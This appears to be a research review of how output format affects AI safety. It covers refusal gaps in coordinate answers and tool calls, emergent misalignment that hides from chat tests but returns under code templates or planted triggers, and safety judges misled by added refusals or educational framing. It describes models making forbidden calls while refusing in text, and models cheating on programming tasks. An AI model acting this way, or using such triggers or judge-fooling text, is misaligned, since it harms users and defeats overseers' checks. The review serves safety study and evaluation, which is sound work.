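Some models accept images and can answer by marking a point or a box on them, which is called visual grounding. A robot can then move to the marked object, or a program can click on it. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse as often when they answer this way as when they answer in words. They made 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair used the same image and question, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a point or box. In one example, a model refused to say where in a room someone could take drugs without staff noticing, but drew a box around a suitable area.

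All five models refused less often when they had to answer in coordinates rather than words. On average, they refused 62.9 percent of directly harmful requests in words and 19.4 percent in coordinates. The rates were 75.9 and 16.7 percent for questions that invited a stereotype about people in the image, and 43.8 and 12.7 percent for questions about causing physical accidents. Failure to find the right object cannot explain the gap, because the safety judge counted an empty answer or a box around a harmless object as a refusal. Such failures would have raised the refusal rate for coordinates.

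The researchers next added a safety instruction to the system text. In a further version, they also told the model it could refuse by returning fixed placeholder coordinates. The table shows how often four of the models refused directly harmful requests for coordinates.

| Model | No safety instruction | Safety instruction | Instruction and placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 88.8% | 88.3% |
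| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.7% | 20.9% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.7% | 31.0% | 39.5% |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The placeholder helped Gemini and Qwen on these requests, but on the stereotype questions both refused less often with it than with the safety instruction alone. In every test, the models still refused less often in coordinates than in words. With the placeholder, Qwen also refused 43.7 percent of a set of harmless requests for answers in words, up from none.

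Lack of room to refuse is only part of the explanation. VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the stereotype questions, its reasoning favoured refusal 64.5 percent of the time, yet the model marked a target in more than 99 percent of its answers.

Shayegani and colleagues see this as mismatched generalisation, because safety training teaches models to refuse in words while training on images teaches them to answer with coordinates. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL. When the refusal examples were only in words, the model's refusal rate for directly harmful coordinate requests fell from 9.7 to 1.8 percent. When the examples were only for coordinate requests, that rate rose to 94.2 percent, and refusals in words also rose, from 78.0 to 95.6 percent. Some of that gain reflects greater general caution, since this version refused 55.0 percent of the harmless requests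 in a separate test, up from 15.3 percent.

### Tool calls after a refusal in chat

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a payment system. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and inputs in a fixed structure, and other software carries it out. An agent always has room to refuse, because it can reply in text and make no call. But text and tool calls are separate outputs, so an agent can refuse in its text and still make the call.

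In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often a model's text and its tool calls disagree. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tools for work in fields such as finance and medicine. They used fixed rules to detect forbidden calls and a search for refusal phrases to classify the text. They counted a run as a gap if the model made a forbidden call but refused in its text, and the text revealed no private data.

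All six models had runs in which they refused but still made the forbidden call. There were 219 such runs even when the system text told the model to check that each call was authorised. If that count covers all of the roughly 4,500 jailbreak runs planned with this instruction, it is about 5 percent of them. Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but they scored the last message, which came after all the calls, so in some runs the model may have fetched private data and only then declined to pass it on. That is still a failure, because the model had already made the forbidden call, but it differs from refusing and acting at the same time.

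A low gap rate can also mislead, since a model that never refuses in text has a gap rate of zero. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by counting only requests that a model refused in chat:

divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

The 2,304 prompts present each request as plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus wording meant to pressure the model. Half the requests are harmful and half are harmless.

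| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Divergence with tools | Divergence with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

A model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to its behaviour with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. Command R's low divergence is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the model called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

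In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied the moment when an agent decides to call a tool. They gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page, and a tool that could fetch the page. The models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6 percent of their tool calls. This share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 46.6 percent for Mistral-Nemo.

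Fetching a page does little harm by itself, and a cautious agent might want to read it before deciding. But 86.8 percent of Mistral-Nemo's calls led to a harmful response, and 46.6 percent came with a refusal, so at least a third came with a refusal and still led to a harmful response.

Counting calls can also understate harm. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8 percent of the harmful requests, but it gave a harmful response without fetching anything for another 59.5 percent. An evaluation that checked only what followed a call would have missed most of the harm.

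Nawal and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on plain-text refusals, without any tool calls in the data. In three of the seven models, the rate of calls on harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, and the models still made at least 94.9 percent of the harmless calls. The other four lost some or all of their ability to use the tool properly. Refusal in words can therefore carry over to tool calls, although it did not carry over to coordinates in Qwen3-VL.

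### Whether format or the task explains the gap

Giving a model tools adds tool descriptions to the prompt, usually in JSON, lets it answer with a tool call, and changes the task from explaining something to doing it. In Gupta and colleagues' prompts, the wording also differed, because the versions with tools named specific tools and the chat versions did not. Their divergence figures therefore don't show how much each of these changes contributed.

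They could test whether a weaker refusal signal explains the unsafe calls. In each model they found a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and used it as a measure of refusal. The signal along this direction was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. They then restored the signal to its level in chat by replacing the activations h with

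h′ = h + (c − h · r) r

where r is the direction, scaled to length 1, h · r is the strength of the signal with tools, and c is its strength for the same request in chat. If the weak signal were the whole cause, the unsafe calls should have disappeared.

Restoring the signal removed 13 percent of Llama's unsafe calls, 20 percent of Mistral's, 24 percent of Qwen's, 34 percent of Command R's and 90 percent of Gemma's. In most of these cases the model made no call, and between 80 and 96 percent of the remaining calls were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than how safe the call is.

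The direction may not represent refusal in every model. If it does, removing it in chat should make refusals rarer. This happened in Mistral, Command R and, slightly, Llama, but Qwen and Gemma refused more. Gemma's 90 percent is therefore weak evidence that the refusal signal was responsible. In Llama, the signal was not measurably weaker with tools, so there was little reason to expect restoring it to have much effect. The test suggests that something besides this signal causes many unsafe calls, but it does not show whether the cause is the format or the task.

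A more direct test keeps the task the same and changes only the layout of the tool descriptions. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 400 harmful requests and a closely matched harmless version of each. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58 percent of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 3 percent as an agent. The researchers measured how well a refusal direction taken from chat separated harmful from harmless requests. Their score is the probability that a random harmful request has a stronger refusal signal than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

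| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, lengthened with harmless text | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent, tools described in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Agent, same tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent, JSON with invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Describing the tools in plain text instead of JSON recovered between half and nearly four fifths of the lost separation. Keeping the JSON but replacing its words with invented ones recovered little or none, so the loss came mainly from the layout and not from what the tools could do. Pan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on tool use has taught models to treat JSON descriptions as a cue to act.

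They also computed the average difference in Llama's activations between the JSON and plain-text versions, and subtracted it from the model's activations. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 5.0 to 47.5 percent, and harmful calls fell from 95.0 to 45.0 percent. Doubling the strength of the subtraction made 77.5 percent of the outputs unusable. They did not compare these results with subtracting a random direction of the same strength, so some of the weaker subtraction's effect could also come from disturbing the model.

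The layout of tool descriptions affects commercial models less consistently than Llama and Qwen. Pan and colleagues had each model judge whether a request was safe before acting on it, with the tools described in either JSON or plain text. Plain text raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 45.0 to 70.6 percent. Most of the increase came from Qwen and from Llama, whose rate rose from 6.2 to 72.2 percent. Gemini 3.1 Flash's rate rose by 9 points, while GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 66.4 to 57.4 percent.

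Nawal and colleagues also tested the effect of the task by replacing parts of each harmful request with neutral words. Replacing the requested action changed the tool-call rate by 19 points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the topic. These replacements change the meaning of the request, so they measure sensitivity to the task, not to format. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusal appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. The models still represented the harmfulness of the request, but that representation led to refusal less reliably.

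The layout of tool descriptions therefore explains a substantial part of the weaker refusal signal in the three small models that Pan and colleagues examined. It is still unclear how much of the gap in behaviour the layout explains in larger models.

### What JSON output does to accuracy and safety

JSON output can also lower accuracy, and two recent studies disagree about why. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave three models 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by anywhere from −3.4 to +5.7 points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Verma concludes that the loss comes from enforcing the format rather than asking for it.

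Lee and colleagues found the reverse with six open models, four output formats and three harder benchmarks. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6, even though enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 percent. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when merely asked for a format, but enforcement could still cause large losses. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points when the provider enforced XML, a tag-based format, because the model filled the answer field with placeholder text.

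The difference between the studies probably reflects their models and tasks more than a general rule. Verma's average depends heavily on Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a proof that enforcement does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. A large loss like Llama's may therefore mean that the enforced format differed from the one the model would have written.

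Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format. Pan and colleagues' safety check is similar because the model decides whether to help before it has to produce a call.

According to *The Constraint Tax* (2026), enforcing an output format does damage when it turns visible format errors into valid but wrong decisions. When the software expects a letter or a tool call, a refusal in words is a visible format error, and enforcement could turn it into a harmful answer that looks normal.

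Enforced JSON can also make a model safer. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) tested four open models on 300 restaurant orders, some of which the model should not accept because of an allergy, a dietary rule or an unavailable item. Every prompt asked for JSON, and half the runs also enforced the schema. Enforcement reduced wrongly accepted orders from 13.3 to 8.3 percent of all cases for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.0 to 41.7 percent for Gemma-2-2B. It made no significant difference for Qwen3-30B or gpt-oss-120b.

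This is evidence against the idea that JSON always weakens safety, but the schema let the model refuse. With one of the three permitted statuses, the model could reject an order for safety reasons, and with another it could ask the customer for clarification. The improvement was also uneven. Averaged over the models, wrongly accepted orders fell by only 0.9 points when the model should have rejected the order because of an allergy. They fell by 6.6 points when the item was unavailable, and by the same amount when the order could be filled safely but the model's version still contained the allergen. Li did not test the schema without the rejection status, which would have shown how much the option to refuse contributed.

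## Misbehaviour that appears only in the format in which it was learned

Misbehaviour, like safety training, may not carry over from one format to another. Fine-tuning can teach a model to misbehave in one format while it still behaves well in others, so a safety test in ordinary chat may not detect the misbehaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code and never warned the user. The model then gave harmful responses to questions unrelated to programming. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. This spread of misbehaviour from narrow training data to unrelated subjects is called emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues exclude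 bad answers on the training subject itself and errors caused by a loss of ability from their definition.

Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response normally counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

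*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, its share of misaligned answers was 20 percent, rising to 65 percent when the questions resembled the coding tasks.

### Fixes that pass the usual tests

Dubiński and colleagues tested three ways of removing emergent misalignment. The first mixes the bad training data with ordinary helpful conversations, and the second fine-tunes the model on such conversations afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds a prompt during training that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable. Developers then leave the prompt out when people use the model, hoping the behaviour will disappear too.

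All three methods greatly reduced misaligned answers to the usual questions, often to almost none. The misalignment returned when the prompt resembled the training data, a pattern the researchers call conditional misalignment. The table shows the results for mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations. The code template is a system prompt that tells the model to fill in a form and write its answer as a Python string.

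| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned without the template | Misaligned with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The eight questions were the same with and without the template, and GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the template before fine-tuning. Diluting the insecure code therefore kept the usual test from detecting most of the misalignment but did not remove it.

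Other code-like prompts also brought the misalignment back, including one that placed the question inside the skeleton of a small web application and one that asked the model to fill in Python variables. A sentence saying that the user was a professional Python programmer had a weaker effect on GPT-4o. Code layout therefore seems to matter as well as the subject of programming, although the code-like prompts also added more text than the sentence did.

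DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code, and again when bad security advice replaced the code. In the second case, the trigger was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

Fine-tuning on good conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, and 0.41 percent of its answers with the code template were misaligned (about ten of at most 2,400). Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, was about the same as before any fine-tuning.

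Inoculation prompting could turn the training prompt into a trigger for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they tested the model with the same prompt, 21.6 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training responses, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them.

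For DeepSeek-V3.1, the equivalent rate was 18.4 percent. It fell to 3.1 percent when the training responses included step-by-step reasoning, and to 6.3 percent when they kept only the tags around the reasoning. The tags alone may have helped, but the tags-only responses came from a model running in its reasoning mode and may have differed in other ways.

The trigger can also be a stated purpose. After training that included examples of users asking for insecure code to use in teaching, GPT-4.1 behaved well on the plain questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when a similar classroom explanation accompanied them. GPT-4o's rate was 0.3 percent, so even closely related models can differ.

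### The same content as advice and as code

Dubiński and colleagues changed the format of the test, and Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also changed the format of the training data. They rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks. For example, an answer about blood donation became a function that decides who may donate. They did the same with another dataset that causes emergent misalignment, a set of chat answers expressing unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also turned insecure code into conversations in which the assistant recommends it.

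The share of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5 percent after these changes. Li, Dai and colleagues suggest that training has more effect when its format is closer to that of the test questions. This could explain why medical advice caused less misalignment when rewritten as code. But they also describe a drop when insecure code was rewritten as advice, which should have increased misalignment if they were right. The rewriting may itself have weakened the examples, since a short function leaves out most of what a conversation conveys.

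The test questions were ordinary chat questions, so the lower rates also don't show that the models trained on code were safer overall. Some of their misalignment might have appeared only with a code template, as it did in GPT-4o.

The researchers then compared how different training sets changed the models internally. For each fine-tuned model, they calculated a direction for misalignment by subtracting average activations, as Zhao and colleagues did for refusal. The table shows the cosine similarity between pairs of these directions, averaged over layers.

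| Model | Training sets compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in chat | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

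Training sets in similar formats produced similar directions even when their subjects were different. Only the pair with medical advice in both formats keeps the content roughly the same, and its similarity of 0.46 suggests that format changes part of what the model learns. The results for Olmo and Qwen are not directly comparable, because the researchers did not use the same pairs for both models. Olmo's low figures for insecure code could come from the difference in subject as well as format.

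An experiment on Olmo supports the view that the misalignment directions differ in their effects. After Olmo was trained on bad medical advice, 4.48 percent of its answers were misaligned. Removing this model's own misalignment direction from its activations reduced the rate to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28 percent. A safeguard based on one training format could therefore increase misalignment in a model trained on another.

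Li, Dai and colleagues also argue that misalignment spreads most to questions that the original model represents as similar to the training data. They measured the distance of a question from that data as

d = 1 − cos(h, μ)

where h is the original model's activations for the question and μ is the average of its activations for the training prompts. Across twelve combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so closer questions got more harmful answers. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 questions and the best layer for each model, so they overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single question.

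Olmo and Qwen differ in a comparison that tests this argument. The researchers told the models to act evil before any fine-tuning and measured the same correlation. For Qwen3.5-27B it was −0.08, compared with −0.86 after training on insecure code. For Olmo it was −0.66, compared with −0.65 after training. Olmo may simply be most likely to give evil answers to the questions closest to the insecure code, whatever the cause.

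Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of the test questions also changed how harmful the answers were. On a 100-point scale, average harmfulness scores varied by 51.5 points for a Qwen model trained on medical advice and by 58.7 points for Olmo trained on insecure code. Some random tokens are words that could change a question's meaning, and the spread probably reflects the most extreme of 200 additions. Still, the result suggests that a fine-tuned model can give harmful answers to one version of a question and harmless answers to an almost identical one.

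### Planted triggers, learned associations and changes of topic

Someone can plant a format as a trigger for misbehaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models to show an unwanted trait when the prompt asked for it and contained a particular password. Other training examples paired a wrong password with a good response. In all six of their setups, the correct password produced the trait much more strongly than any of nine wrong passwords or three altered versions of the correct one.

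A layout can also serve as a planted trigger. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 questions with answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Only the 90 questions included an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. When a later question included this instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time, but it behaved normally otherwise.

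A format can unintentionally become a trigger for bad behaviour because the two often appear together in the training data. This is the most likely explanation for the code templates, since the insecure examples all looked like programming tasks. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) tested whether this happens even when the training data has no good examples in another format. Every training example paired an instruction to put the response between start and end tags with a response containing bad medical advice. With the tag instruction, Qwen 2.5 gave misaligned answers 22.8 percent of the time, Llama 3.1 13.0 percent and Gemma 3 12.2 percent. Without it, the rates were between 0 and 1 percent.

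Saxena concludes that good examples are unnecessary. But the models had already been trained as helpful assistants, mostly on requests without such tags, so this earlier training may have provided the contrast that good examples would supply. The risk is the same in practice, because companies usually fine-tune models that are already assistants.

Ordinary training data also create such associations. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. In about 250 of its training examples, the user asks when someone invented something they did not invent, and the response corrects the mistake. The model learned to deny true claims in the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing these examples, or adding ones with true premises, reduced the error. This result is direct evidence that the training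 data caused the association, as were the edits that gave "Chicken" the effect of "Okay" in Olmo.

LaTeX, a notation for formulas, had a similar effect. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23 percent of the problems contained LaTeX, and 65 percent of the responses used a Python mathematics package. Adding LaTeX to other problems made the model use the package 50 percent more often. The model could not run the code, so it sometimes made up the results, and its accuracy fell.

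Sometimes a prompt only returns the conversation to the subject of the bad training data. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad legal, medical or security advice, mixed with good general examples, and put a sentence about the same field before each test question. When a sentence about a divorce came before "I've had enough of my husband", a model trained on bad legal advice might recommend hiding assets, which is the narrow behaviour it learned rather than emergent misalignment. The same can happen without added text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that "How do I make a quick buck?" is already a financial question, so a model trained on risky financial advice may answer it badly for that reason alone.

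Mai and Kaczér found that sentences about the training field raised the share of misaligned answers to 18.9 percent for security, 41.9 percent for legal and 58.2 percent for medical advice. A change of topic did not explain most of this, because the rates were still 17.0, 35.9 and 52.4 percent when the researchers left out prompts that a reader could take as a request for advice in that field. Sentences about everyday matters gave much lower rates, between 1.1 and 11.7 percent.

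### Telling the triggers apart

Domingues and colleagues recommend comparing the model trained on bad responses with a second model fine-tuned on the same prompts with good responses. If the second model also misbehaves in the suspicious format, the prompt itself is probably the cause. If only the first model does, researchers can check whether its harmful answers are about the training topic. For example, if a model trained on faulty code insults women when asked about gender roles, its answer is not about programming, even if the question comes in a code template.

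Varying the format can show how broad the trigger is. Saxena argues that a classic planted trigger stops working when reworded, while a learned association only weakens. In one test, the original tag instruction gave a rate of 21.8 percent, and two reworded versions gave 11.2 and 10.0 percent. But both versions still named the same tags, so the model might have been responding to those tokens rather than to the instruction's meaning. Changing the tag names while keeping the rest of the instruction would distinguish these explanations.

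Even deliberately planted triggers can be imprecise. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models to link misbehaviour to an invented token. The models often still gave misaligned answers when the token was replaced with English synonyms or the prompt containing it was negated, though the effect varied widely between training runs. A trigger's breadth therefore cannot show whether someone planted it. Establishing that requires evidence about how the training data were made.

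To test whether an association between a format and bad responses causes the misbehaviour, researchers can find formats that occur mainly with bad responses, add good responses in the same format and retrain the model. If the misbehaviour disappears in that format, the association was probably the cause. Mai and Kaczér did this with their sentences about the user's situation, attaching sentences from the bad training data to harmless questions with good answers. This reduced misaligned answers to 2.6 percent for security, 6.1 percent for legal and 12.8 percent for medical advice. The models still gave bad advice when directly asked for it in the training field, so the added data reduced the wider effect without removing the narrow behaviour.

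### What a clean result in one format supports

A test that finds no misaligned responses is evidence about the model, questions and format tested. If none of 800 independent responses is misaligned, the true rate in that format is probably below about 0.4 percent. But the usual test asks each of eight questions 100 times, so it is weaker evidence about other questions than a test with 800 different questions would be. It also sets no such limit on the rate in another format, as GPT-4o's results with the code template show.

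A clean result for one model does not show that the training data are harmless. Mai and Kaczér found little emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B after training it on Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Even with the code template, the rate was at most 2.4 percent. The same kind of data had a large effect on GPT-4o.

A developer who knows the fine-tuning data can test the model in the formats used there, and in reworded and partly changed versions of them. Outside testers rarely know the data, so this is harder for them. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* that a prompt's wording only partly predicts whether it will bring misbehaviour back. They used Qwen2.5 models in which inoculation prompting had suppressed misalignment. The similarity between a test prompt's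 activations and those of the training examples had a rank correlation with the misalignment rate of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. For similarity of wording and meaning, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51.

The difference was larger for a harmless formatting habit, writing in capital letters, where activations gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 and text similarity gave slightly negative ones. Comparing activations could help testers choose which prompts to try, but it requires access to the model and to examples of the suspected training data. Training a model to respond consistently across formats is another option, but it can entrench existing misalignment.

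Tests also need to cover the kind of work a model will do. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training with chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but in some tests where the model acted as an agent, up to 70 percent of the misalignment remained.

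## Format effects in safety judges and tests of evaluation awareness

Many studies of refusal and misbehaviour rely on a safety judge, whose verdict can depend on the style of a response or the wording of the judge's own instructions. This is a particular risk in research on formatting, because changing the layout of a request often changes the layout of the response. A change in the judge's errors can then look like a change in the model's safety. Similarly, probes that test whether a model recognises an evaluation can detect its format instead, because evaluations usually look different from ordinary requests.

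### Additions that change a safety verdict

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 600 published responses to harmful requests, half of them harmful and half refusals. The researchers added a fixed piece of text before or after each response without changing the response itself. Six additions were meant to make a harmful response sound safe, and three to make a refusal sound dangerous.

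The table shows how often an addition turned a correct verdict on a harmful response into a wrong one. The noise floor is how often a judge's verdicts varied when it scored the same text three times. The last column gives the worst result for an addition that changed only the tone, such as a disclaimer.

| Judge | Noise floor | Apparent refusal added | Educational purpose added | Tone changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
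| GPT-4o-mini | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shorter rubric | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most judges resisted most additions, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, a model built to filter harmful content, had serious weaknesses. An apparent refusal misled GPT-4o-mini most often, while a claimed educational purpose had the largest effect on Llama Guard 4. GPT-4o-mini's error rate was still 18.2 percent when the researchers took the majority of three verdicts. No addition affected OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, also built for filtering, beyond its noise floor.

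The two most effective additions each made a new claim about the response or its purpose, as well as changing the style. The harmful text remained in full, so the changed verdicts were errors. The evidence that tone alone misleads judges is weaker. Additions that changed only the tone caused errors in 2.1 percent of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 1.7 percent for Llama Guard 4. These rates are above the noise floors, but no single tone-only addition produced a statistically significant shift towards "safe" on harmful responses after correction for multiple tests.

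Some additions improved the verdicts. Adding a disclaimer before the responses led Claude to correctly label ten harmful ones that it had previously missed, and adding a moralising ending corrected 16 such errors by Llama Guard 4. The added text may have made it easier for the judges to detect that the content was dangerous.

The two versions of GPT-4o-mini differ only in their rubric, the written instructions for grading. Under the shorter rubric, the judge must ignore tone and framing and look only for harmful content that someone could act on. This reduced errors caused by the apparent refusal by more than a factor of ten, although the longer rubric already included a warning that a refusal followed by harmful detail was unsafe. The rubrics also differ in wording, so this comparison does not show that shorter rubrics are better in general. On refusals followed by a lecture, the error rate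 was 2.3 percent with the shorter rubric and 0.4 percent with the longer one.

The eighth judge simply searched for refusal phrases. One short addition made it misclassify all 287 refusals it had previously recognised. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that some answer-checking judges accepted even a single blank space as a correct answer, while specially retrained judges did not.

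Human annotators checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as errors. In the other ten, the benchmark's label was wrong. The responses came from four older models, and the general-purpose judges were small or mid-sized, so the rates may differ for today's strongest models.

### Rewritten responses and comparisons between models

The style of a whole response can also affect a judge's verdict, even when nobody is trying to mislead the judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses as bulleted lists, news reports and stories. Human annotators labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels and agreed with those labels almost perfectly. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses that each of four judges missed.

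| Judge | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Only 50 of the responses were unsafe, so each one missed adds 2 percentage points to a judge's miss rate. WildGuard's increase for stories was from one missed response to six, and that of HarmBench's judge was from six to 18. WildGuard had the best overall accuracy on the original responses, but it missed every unsafe response when the researchers surrounded the harmful text with harmless text. A judge that is accurate on ordinary responses can therefore still be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

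Some judges compare two responses and decide which is safer. In *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), eleven such judges compared a response with a copy that began with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. On a scale from −100 to 100, where 100 means always preferring the copy with the apology, GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 and Command R scored −49. Command R Plus scored close to zero, the ideal. Safe responses often begin with an apology, so many judges have probably learned to treat apologies as a sign of safety.

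The effect was smaller when the two responses came from different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points. Changing the order of the responses shifted the win rate by up to 29 points. Making them longer without changing their meaning had almost no effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined the votes of three judges, chosen partly because some of their biases were in opposite directions. This reduced the effects of apology and order but did not remove them.

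The judges agreed with human annotators on 62 to 71 percent of the comparisons, but those with higher agreement were not necessarily less affected by these influences. If most of the safe responses in a test set contain apologies, a judge can agree with people by relying on the apologies rather than assessing safety.

### How a judge's errors can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models each receive 1,000 harmful requests and give unsafe responses to 300 of them. Model A answers in lists and Model B in stories. A safety judge detects every unsafe list but misses one in ten unsafe stories, and it never labels a safe response unsafe. It therefore counts 300 unsafe responses from A and 270 from B, giving attack success rates of 30 and 27 percent, although the true rate is 30 percent for both.

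B can even look safer when it is less safe. If it gave 320 unsafe responses, the judge would count 288, still fewer than A's 300. The ranking would be correct only if B's true rate were above 33.3 percent. For a judge that also makes the opposite error, the measured rate is

r = u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f

where u is the true share of unsafe responses, m is the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses, and f is the share of safe responses that it labels unsafe.

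Eiras and colleagues measured error rates for HarmBench's judge that would produce a larger gap. The judge missed 14 percent of unsafe lists and 36 percent of unsafe stories, and it labelled 16 percent of safe lists and 14 percent of safe stories unsafe. If both models had a true unsafe rate of 30 percent, A, which writes lists, would score 37 percent and B, which writes stories, would score 29 percent. The exact gap is uncertain because the error rates come from small samples.

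Testing more requests doesn't remove this kind of error. In the first example, the 3-point difference could be due to chance with 1,000 requests per model, while with 10,000 it would be statistically significant but just as misleading. Researchers can correct for the error by having people label a sample of responses in each style, estimating m and f from those labels, and solving the equation for u.

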